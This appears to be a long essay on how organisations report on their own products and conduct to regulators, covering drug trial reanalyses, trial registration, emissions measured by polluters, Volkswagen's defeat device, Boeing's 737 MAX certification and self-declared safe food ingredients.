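GSK told the researchers that the article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was false, fraudulent or misleading. This defense depends on how much those authors contributed. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft from a summary of the drug company's report, with limited input from the named authors.

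Some of the errors look unintentional. The reanalysts checked the original forms of 93 patients and found that the company's database had missed 14% of the adverse events on paroxetine and 13% of those on placebo. Deliberate concealment would probably have produced a larger gap between the two groups. The company was also using the same coding system for its other work at the time. The evidence of under-reporting is stronger for the article than for the database, since the company's own report already contained the failed main outcomes and two more suicidal patients than the article reported.

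Le Noury and colleagues, who reanalyzed Study 329, disclose interests of their own. One had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and a law firm had paid another to analyze documents for a class action over the study. They coded the adverse events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, which limits bias from these interests, and they published their data. They acknowledge that other researchers could classify some of the suicidal cases differently.

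### What the regulator sees and what doctors read

In both cases the FDA had better information than the journals' readers. Merck reported the three extra heart attacks to the agency in August 2000, before the article appeared without them, and the FDA posted a review with the full count in February 2001, according to a timeline in the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. *No correction, no retraction, no apology, no comment* (Doshi, 2015) recounts that an FDA officer who reviewed Study 329 in 2002 called it a "failed trial".

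The FDA receives the plan before the trial and the raw data afterwards, so a company that wants approval can't easily hide a failed trial or switch the main outcome. This protects approval decisions better than it protects later prescribing, because few doctors read FDA reviews, and the reviews used to be hard to get. For the eight older drugs in their 2008 study, Turner et al. relied on paper copies that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

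American doctors may also prescribe a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved. In 2002, the year of the FDA officer's verdict, they wrote more than two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents, according to the New York attorney general's office. All were for unapproved uses, and they followed a marketing campaign that praised the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety" in Study 329. New York sued GSK in 2004. In 2012 GSK paid a $3 billion fine, partly for promoting paroxetine fraudulently, according to Retraction Watch's *Re-analysis of controversial Paxil study shows drug ineffective and unsafe for teens* (2015).

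Corrections reached doctors slowly. The *New England Journal of Medicine* learned of the extra heart attacks in 2001 but assumed they had come too late for the article. It published its expression of concern in December 2005, more than a year after Merck withdrew Vioxx. In August 2026, Gong, Zeng and colleagues were still examining how far older trials with data problems influence estimates of which drugs work, in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*.

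The FDA's record isn't an independent measurement even when the agency has access to the data, because the sponsor collects and codes that data. If an adverse event is recorded on a patient's form but never entered in the company's database, the FDA can easily miss it too.

### Registration before and after 2000

A public registry gives everyone part of the FDA's advantage. If researchers must state their main outcome before they have results, readers can see whether they later switched it. The American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require advance registration, and a 2007 law required registration for many trials and called for a public database of results.

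*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all of which had funding from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had registered before publication, but none of the earlier ones had. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome, so they might have reported success about as often as the earlier trials if they had been free to choose which outcome to report.

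This comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin mention that routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials. They state that their design does not allow conclusions about cause. Also, 18 of the 25 later trials on their list had started before the registry opened. Registration may have stopped researchers in those 18 trials from switching outcomes at the end, but it could not have influenced the original design.

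Null results are also common in very large trials generally. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 very large trials found a significant benefit on the main outcome. The heart trials had public funding, so they are weak evidence about trials that companies run alone, even though companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later heart trials.

The better reporting of newer antidepressants also came after the registration rules. Turner and colleagues think the rules played a major part, but they point out that lawsuits and bad publicity might have changed companies' behavior anyway.

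Compliance with the rules remains incomplete. By early 2022, the American government could have charged more than $5 billion in fines for unreported results, but it had not collected them. In the deterrence formula, the penalty is large but the chance of paying it is close to zero. Many journals that officially require advance registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. More than 300 journals in various fields now offer to accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results, which removes the reward for a favorable finding. Few major medical journals had adopted this practice by 2022.

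## Pollution measured and reported by the polluter

Outsiders can measure the pollution that leaves a factory without the company's help, using a plane, a satellite or a portable gas analyzer, whereas only the sponsor's researchers examine the patients in a drug trial. Researchers who took such measurements have often found more pollution than the official figures showed, from about 1.6 times to more than 60 times as much. The 60-fold gap arose mainly because the reported figures left out whole groups of compounds, so a bigger gap is not better evidence of dishonesty.

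### Meters, samples and emission factors

The most direct way to track a plant's emissions is with a continuous monitor, an instrument in the chimney that records the concentration of a gas every few minutes. The plant usually owns and maintains the monitor, which misses anything that escapes elsewhere. A cheaper way is to sample emissions on a few days a year and assume the other days were similar. If the plant knows the dates in advance, it can run its filters at full power on those days.

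Where measuring costs too much, companies calculate. An emission factor is the average amount of a pollutant released by one unit of some activity, such as burning a tonne of coal or running a gas well for a year. The usual formula is

E = A × EF × (1 − R)

where E is the emissions, A the amount of activity, EF the emission factor and R the share of the pollutant that control equipment removes.

Suppose a gas company has 100 well sites with no control equipment, and the official emission factor is 2 tonnes of methane per site per year. The company reports 200 tonnes. But the factor comes from a 20-year-old survey, and worn equipment now leaks 3 tonnes per site, or 300 tonnes. A hatch on one storage tank also sticks open and releases 50 kg an hour for 60 days before anyone notices, which adds 72 tonnes. The true total is 372 tonnes, almost twice the reported figure, although the company counted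 its sites correctly and used the factor it was given.

Letting plants choose how they estimate emissions can also lower the reported total, even if no plant falsifies an entry. Suppose ten plants each have calculated emissions of 100 tonnes, but five really emit 80 and five emit 120. If the rules accept either a calculation or a measurement, the cleaner plants will measure and the dirtier ones will calculate. Together they will report 900 tonnes but emit 1,000.

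### Methane from American oil and gas

Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas. It leaks from wells, tanks and pipelines at many thousands of sites, so official totals have depended heavily on emission factors. In 2018 a study from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, tested the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) total. Scientists measured emissions from the ground at individual facilities and checked the results from aircraft, in areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. Scaled up nationally, the results implied that 2.3% of the gas produced in 2015 had escaped, about 1.6 times the 1.4% implied by the EPA's inventory, according to Colorado State University's *Study finds U.S. oil and gas methane emissions 60 percent higher* (2018). The scientists thought the inventory probably missed gas released when equipment was malfunctioning,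 like the stuck hatch in the example.

Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2024), in *US oil and gas system emissions*, found a larger gap. They combined about a million aerial measurements of sites in six regions, which produced 52% of US onshore oil and 29% of US gas. Emissions averaged about three times government estimates. They ranged from 0.75% of gas production in one region to 9.63% in another with fast-growing oil production. According to Technology Networks, emissions in the surveyed parts of Pennsylvania and Colorado matched or were below the EPA's estimates.

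The threefold gap is an average for those six regions, not for the whole country. The planes flew by day, and The Durango Herald notes that emissions could be lower at night. Crews do much of their maintenance in daylight, and some of that work vents gas. The researchers have since issued a correction, with *Data and code for correction to 'US oil and gas system emissions'*, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

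Evan Sherwin told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that roughly 1% of sites produced about half of the emissions in most cases. This makes it hard to set an accurate emission factor, even with an honest survey. If surveyors measure 50 sites at random, they have a 61% chance of missing the worst 1% entirely, and their factor will then be about half the true average. If they include one of the worst sites, the factor will typically be about 50% too high. The factor is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and companies have less reason to ask for a new survey when it is low.

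Both studies compare measurements with government estimates, which draw on companies' reports but differ from them. They show that the system as a whole undercounted methane, but they cannot show that a particular company under-reported. Where a rule prescribes the factor, the company has to use it.

The industry's response to a better method reveals more about what companies knew. Under President Biden, the EPA revised the methane part of its reporting rule to make companies count more of their emissions. *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data* (Santarsiero, 2026) reports that at a private trade-group meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the revision a "major PR headache" and asked how companies would explain the new figures to investors. In 2025, a consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane would rise fourfold to tenfold. In 2026, another consultant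 expected a rise of about 16%. Many companies publicly urged the EPA to keep the reporting program, while the industry privately pressed the agency to weaken the revision.

These remarks come from advisers, and the two forecasts differ widely. But the remarks are evidence that people in the industry expected the old method to leave out emissions, and that some companies preferred to keep it.

### Uncounted compounds in the Canadian oil sands

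The largest gap comes from Alberta, where companies extract heavy oil from sand. Scientists from Canada's federal environment department made 30 flights over the region in April, June and July 2018. They and colleagues at Yale measured all the carbon in organic gases, while companies had mostly reported a narrower group, the volatile organic compounds, which evaporate easily.

*Total organic carbon measurements reveal major gaps in petrochemical emissions reporting* (He, Ditto and colleagues, 2024) found that emissions were 20 to 64 times what the companies had reported. The measured emissions were equivalent to about 1% of the petroleum extracted, and to the organic carbon emissions from all other sources in Canada combined. Most of the excess consisted of heavier compounds that evaporate more slowly and that the companies had not counted.

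Seasonal variation cannot explain a gap this large. Even if the sites had emitted nothing in the nine months without flights, a 20-fold gap would still be fivefold over the year. However, much of the gap comes from compounds that the planes measured but that were missing from the reports altogether. The ratio is therefore a good measure of how much pollution the reporting system missed, but not of how badly companies estimated what they had to report.

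The Pathways Alliance, a group of the largest oil-sands producers, replied that its members measured emissions using standards set by the federal environment department. The companies typically estimate emissions from each smokestack, vehicle and other source and add them up, and Mongabay (2024) notes that these methods may be legal. The evidence doesn't show that anyone concealed the heavier compounds, or whether the companies knew how much was escaping. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether this was under-reporting or the result of a badly written rule.

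### Chimney monitors and satellites in China

A continuous monitor makes emission factors unnecessary, but its owner may be able to tamper with it. China's coal power plants had until July 2014 to meet tighter limits on sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages the lungs and causes acid rain. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) checked the plants' monitor readings against satellite measurements of the air above them.

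After the deadline, the concentrations recorded by the monitors fell by 13.9%. The satellite measurements also fell, but on average by only about half as much. This ratio of 0.5 compares the two declines, so it does not mean that the plants emitted twice what they reported.

Satellite readings could also fall less than monitor readings even if plants reported honestly. A satellite measures sulfur dioxide from every source in the area, including steelworks and household stoves. If power plants produced half of it and nothing else changed, a 14% cut at the plants would reduce the total by 7%, and the ratio of the satellite drop to the monitor drop would be 0.5. The monitors also record the gas's concentration, not total emissions, so a plant that burned more coal could release more sulfur dioxide at the same reading.

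The differences between regions are more suspicious. Karplus and colleagues found that the monitors and satellites agreed less where the limits had tightened most. Plants there had to make the largest cuts, so they had the most to gain from a false reading. But these regions may also have had more pollution from other industries, which would weaken the link between the plants' emissions and the satellite measurements. Tampering would produce this pattern, but to identify a plant that tampered, someone would have to put a second instrument in the same chimney.

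### Auditors chosen by the plants in Gujarat

Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat did measure the same pollutants at the same outlets. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visited three times a year to sample the plant's air and water pollution. The plant chose and paid the auditor. On paper, the system had safeguards: the regulator recertified auditors every two years, no auditor could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licenses.

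The low price of audits was already a reason to doubt them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while the required visits and laboratory tests cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which was too little for an auditor to have taken all the readings in it.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. They randomly selected about half for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four features:

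- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and plants had to use the one they got.
- A central fund paid every auditor 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

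Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers had independent measurements for both groups.

#### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as between 75% and 100% of it. The independent checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

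The true readings did not bunch below the limit, so the plants had not cleaned up just enough to comply. The checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who was only understating high readings would have had no reason to overstate low ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper for auditors to report narrow compliance by default than to measure properly.

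The table gives approximate results for all the air and water pollutants, based on the study's regression estimates.

| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: checks | New system: auditors | New system: checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit | 37% | 10% | 18% | 9% |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the central fund paid them. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

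Higher pay alone does not explain the change either. The new fee was about 21,000 rupees higher than the old average price, but an auditor who had previously taken no readings would have spent about 26,000 more to do the work properly. Without the risk of a check, such an auditor could have earned more by keeping the fee and continuing to invent readings.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it does not show how much each contributed. Some separate evidence for the accuracy bonus comes from reported pollution at the plants under the new system, which fell through the first year and then jumped when the bonus began. But everyone under the new system became eligible at the same time, so this comparison depends on assumptions about how reports would have changed without the bonus.

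#### What the plants did next

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, which is borderline statistically significant. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine because the plants had records of violations.

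The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution, while plants slightly over the limit did little to cut theirs. This fits how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of its actions against plants at up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of those against plants at over ten times the limit. So mainly the worst polluters risked closure or a power cut by reporting accurately.

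The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300, though their estimate of what the plants spent on cleaning up is incomplete. They followed the plants for only about two years, and warn that the people making the checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

The evidence of intent is much stronger here than in the methane or oil-sands studies. Auditors reported readings that nobody took, which an outdated emission factor cannot explain. Their reports also hid which plants were cleanest, which an unconscious bias toward the client would not have done. The evidence against the plants is less direct. They chose auditors whose prices were too low to cover real measurements, but the study has no records of what they asked the auditors for.

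### Volkswagen's test mode

Volkswagen is an example of outright falsification. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to detect the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars released far more nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog.

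The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on ordinary roads, hoping to show that the cars could meet the strict American limits. The university's researchers put portable analyzers in two Volkswagens and a BMW. The results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit.

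Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars, found that they still polluted too much, and kept asking why. In September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

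The road tests alone could not have proved fraud. Many other manufacturers' diesel cars in Europe also exceeded the limits on the road, partly because the official test was gentler than real driving. Volkswagen's intent is clear from the software and the guilty plea. The road tests gave regulators a discrepancy that the company then had to explain. The researchers found it only because they measured the cars outside the conditions Volkswagen had prepared for.

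### American reporting and satellites in 2026

About 8,200 large emitters in the United States must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end this requirement for 46 of the 47 categories of emitters. It also proposed to suspend reporting for most of the oil and gas industry until the 2034 reporting year, and to end it permanently for companies that distribute natural gas (EPA, 2025).

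The repeal was not final by mid-2026. In February the EPA moved the deadline for 2025 data from 31 March to 30 October and changed nothing else, according to its *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026). The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* describes signs of a further delay and reports that some states were expanding their own programs. On 29 October the EPA separately proposed changes to its emission standards for oil and gas, with comments open until 18 December, according to Inquisitr's *EPA adds 2 days to comment window on methane emissions proposal* (2026).

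Some businesses have asked the EPA to keep at least part of the reporting program. They use the data to comply with foreign laws and to show that American products have low emissions. These companies benefit from having an official figure, but they benefit more when that figure is low.

Satellites can find some leaks whether or not companies report them. The Environmental Defense Fund launched MethaneSAT in 2024 to measure emissions across whole oil and gas regions, but lost contact with it in June 2025. Other satellites, such as Tanager-1, which carries an instrument for the nonprofit Carbon Mapper, can trace large plumes to single sites. They typically need clear skies and a leak of at least around 100 kg an hour, so they would probably miss the stuck hatch described earlier, which released 72 tonnes at 50 kg an hour.

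## Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX

A new plane has flown only a few thousand hours when the regulator approves it, too few to check the manufacturer's estimate that a system will fail dangerously less than once in ten million flying hours. The regulator can't measure that failure rate the way an outsider can measure a factory's emissions, so approval depends on analysis done mostly by the manufacturer's own engineers.

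Boeing's analysis of MCAS, a piece of software on the 737 MAX, was badly wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two planes. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve Boeing's new aircraft designs, but it delegates much of the checking to a unit inside the company. Boeing employees in this unit decide on the agency's behalf whether parts of a design comply with FAA rules. The FAA keeps some decisions for its own engineers and supervises the rest.

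After the second crash, the FAA asked experts from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had approved the MAX. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019) reports their findings. At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how the company would show that the design complied. The FAA delegated more as work went on, including the MCAS safety documents, which it had originally kept for itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and covered all of Boeing's airliners.

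### How a hazard category determines redundancy

Engineers categorize each possible malfunction by its worst likely effect, and the category limits how often the malfunction may happen. The last column of the table shows how many malfunctions each limit would allow in a year if a fleet of 4,000 planes each flew 3,000 hours.

| Category | Typical effect | Limit per flying hour | Allowed per year |
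|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | 12,000 |
| Major | Much more work, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 120 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 1.2 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the plane | 1 in 1 billion | 0.012 |

Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. A system that relies on one such sensor meets the limit for a major malfunction but not for a hazardous one. If the system compares two independent sensors and switches itself off when they disagree, it activates falsely only when both fail together, about once in 10 billion hours. A catastrophic rating also rules out any design in which one failure can cause the catastrophe. A lower rating can therefore let the company leave out a second sensor and the software and testing that go with it.

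### One sensor for MCAS

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, so they tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated when a sensor showed that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

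Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as hazardous in unusual flight conditions, such as steep high-speed turns. For ordinary flight, in which both crashes began, it chose the lower rating of major, according to Indonesia's accident investigators.

Even with the hazardous rating, Boeing did not use a second sensor. The joint review found that Boeing had multiplied the chance of a malfunction by one in a thousand, the assumed chance that the plane would be in those unusual conditions at the time. For the sensor in the example, this turns one in 100,000 into one in 100 million, which is low enough for a single sensor to pass. The reviewers noted that this was not the standard industry approach. In their view, the one-in-a-thousand figure in the FAA guidance was intended for choosing which flight tests to run.

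A separate company analysis of combined failures could have caught the problem, but for these sensors Boeing examined only the worst combination, with no reading on one side of the plane and a false reading on the other. Boeing had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. It never examined what a single false reading would do to a plane with MCAS.

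### Four seconds to react

Boeing relied on pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS. It assumed that they would notice the problem within one second and respond correctly within three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabilizer would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to correct easily.

The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which malfunction is coming. The joint review found no studies supporting the figure. Three of the four seconds dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots more closely. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected.

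Boeing also had contrary evidence. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a simulator test from November 2012. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and called the result "catastrophic". At least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 included this finding.

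The limits are so strict that even rare slow responses matter, although one slow response doesn't show that pilots typically need ten seconds. If a false activation happens once in 100,000 hours and one crew in a hundred reacts too slowly to save the plane, there will be one crash every 10 million hours on average, a rate 100 times the limit for a catastrophe.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same plane had the same malfunction with a different crew. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer's motor, and they landed safely. Boeing was right that pilots could recover, but this crew had a third pilot's help. The captain did not record the remedy in the maintenance log. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times while other false warnings distracted the pilots. Boeing had assumed that repeated activations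 were no worse than one, because the crew would fully correct each before the next began.

### More authority without a new assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. Flight tests then showed that the plane also handled unacceptably at low speed when it was near a stall. In March 2016 managers approved a version that also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer about 2.5 degrees in one activation, up from about 0.6. The full movement took about nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would have to deal with all 2.5 degrees.

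The joint review found no documented safety analysis of the software after this change. Boeing had decided that high speed was still the critical case, a reasonable starting point because a given stabilizer movement has more effect at high speed. But the new version moved the stabilizer about four times as far and could activate soon after takeoff, when the crew had little altitude to recover.

Some Boeing employees identified the danger. In 2015 one who was acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, one raised concerns about false sensor readings and about MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted these concerns. By his later account to the House committee, Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign without information that his own engineers had.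 He said he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

### What Boeing told the FAA

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, if they emphasized that it was new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed with the plan.

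Boeing had a large financial reason to avoid extra training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines promised a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

Hours after its managers approved the stronger MCAS in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

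FAA staff involved in flight tests had heard about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane had not. Courthouse News reported this from a timeline of the certification published by the Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2020). AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power.

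The joint review found the description of MCAS scattered across several of the documents that Boeing submitted, none of which made clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, which left out the important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design. The House committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the ten-second response, but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to do so.

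The evidence that Boeing deliberately stayed silent is clearer for a different feature, an alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing learned that the alert did not work on most MAX planes. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA accepted a plan to postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the Lion Air crash, when it had already delivered about 200 planes with the fault. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, and the FAA agreed that its safety rules did not require such an alert, but it had to work because it was part of the approved design.

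### Pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed those of its employees who acted on the agency's behalf. Of the respondents, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee obtained the results from a whistleblower.

The survey did not measure whether pressure had changed anyone's decisions. The committee's documents offer more evidence on this. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second response, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. The joint review also found signs of undue pressure, and a procedural obstacle: employees had to try to resolve a concern inside Boeing's unit first, and had to give the unit a summary after any conversation with the FAA.

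These employees worked for the company they were checking, much like the auditors in Gujarat, who were hired by the plants they audited. The Gujarat auditors often invented readings, but at least some of Boeing's employees did the work and raised the right concerns. The system failed mainly because those concerns did not reach anyone outside Boeing who could act on them.

Telling the FAA might not have been enough. In a draft 2020 survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents believed safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43% thought the FAA delegated too much to industry.

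### Concealment, honest error or weak oversight

The House committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". That description fits Boeing's handling of the faulty alert well, and its 2013 decision about how to describe MCAS fairly well. It fits the hazard ratings less well, because the four-second assumption behind them came from FAA guidance. Boeing's engineers also had an honest reason not to think of MCAS as new, since a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version of it.

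Two senior Republicans on the same committee said in a 2020 statement, published by the transport trade journal AJOT, that the FAA had followed its process and that decisions had depended on assumptions that now needed re-evaluating. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But it found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

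Honest error does not easily explain why Boeing kept recording the ten-second result without revisiting the four-second assumption. The disputed choices also all made approval cheaper or quicker, as self-serving bias would predict, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because investigators working back from two crashes were bound to find choices that had understated the danger. Boeing's later conduct is harder to excuse, because by then everyone involved knew how much pilots' reaction times mattered. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of those times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

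Weak oversight made both concealment and error more dangerous. The joint review team believed that direct FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But the FAA had too few engineers to examine everything, and Boeing's description of MCAS gave it little reason to examine that system.

One case cannot show how often aircraft makers underestimate hazards. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages of records because two planes had crashed, and nobody has examined the hazard ratings of safer planes so closely. Accident rates also fell for decades under delegation. By 2019 the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. This record is evidence against the idea that manufacturers' assessments routinely hide fatal defects, but it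 does not prove that the ratings were accurate, because better engines, better training and non-punitive incident reporting contributed to it.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's authority since

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law prohibits companies from putting undue pressure on employees who act for the FAA or giving them work that conflicts with that role. It also requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, a requirement that would have covered MCAS. Congress also repealed two parts of a 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to delegate more. A few months later, the DOT Office of Inspector General was still unsure whether the FAA's oversight could identify the next serious problem in Boeing's unit of employees who act for the agency.

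The FAA had already taken back a different task, certifying that each new plane matches the approved design and is safe to fly before an airline receives it. It took this over for every MAX in 2019 and for Boeing's 787 in 2022. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, because workers had left out the bolts that held it. This was a manufacturing mistake rather than a bad risk estimate. But the FAA was by then issuing the final certificates for all MAX planes, and its inspectors had missed the fault too.

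The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 planes a month, and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued the final certificates in alternating weeks. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing them for all MAX and 787 planes (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). In October the FAA approved the design of the largest MAX after years of delay (Holloway, 2026, *FAA certifies Boeing 737-10, clearing way for deliveries*).

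The FAA justified letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again by noting that its inspectors and Boeing's had reached similar findings during a trial. The comparison is useful because the two groups had different interests. However, Boeing knew its authority depended on the result, much as German banks knew supervisors were watching their default estimates before approving their models. Boeing's inspectors may be less strict now that the trial is over.

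## Food ingredients declared safe by their makers

An American food company can sell a new ingredient without telling any regulator that it exists, whereas Boeing had to show the FAA at least part of its safety analysis before the 737 MAX could carry passengers. New food additives need FDA approval, but the law exempts any ingredient that is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and the company may decide for itself whether its ingredient qualifies.

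### The legal standard

Congress created the exemption in 1958, when it began requiring approval of food additives. Legislators had in mind ingredients such as salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar, according to the legal article *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?* (2025). People had eaten these for so long that reviewing them seemed unnecessary.

The exemption also covers new ingredients. The FDA sets out the criteria in *Regulatory status and review of available information pertaining to tara protein/flour* (2024). "Safe" means that competent scientists are reasonably certain the ingredient does no harm in its intended use. An ingredient can qualify through a substantial history of use in food before 1958, or through scientific evidence. That evidence must be as strong as the FDA would require to approve an additive, and qualified experts must generally accept it. Companies may use unpublished studies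 to support the case, but the main evidence ordinarily has to be published.

The written standard is as strict as the one for additives, but the company decides whether its own ingredient meets it. It can conclude privately that experts generally recognize the ingredient as safe, even if most of them have never heard of it.

### Notices and withdrawals

From the early 1970s a company could ask the FDA to confirm that an ingredient was GRAS, and the agency would rule after inviting public comment. In 1997 the FDA, short of staff, proposed a simpler procedure, which *Secret Ingredients* (2013) describes. A company may send the FDA a notice with its evidence, and the FDA replies with one of three letters. A "no questions" letter means the FDA does not dispute the company's conclusion, though it has not reached its own. An "insufficient basis" letter means the notice does not support the conclusion.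 The FDA sends a "cease to evaluate" letter when the company asks it to stop.

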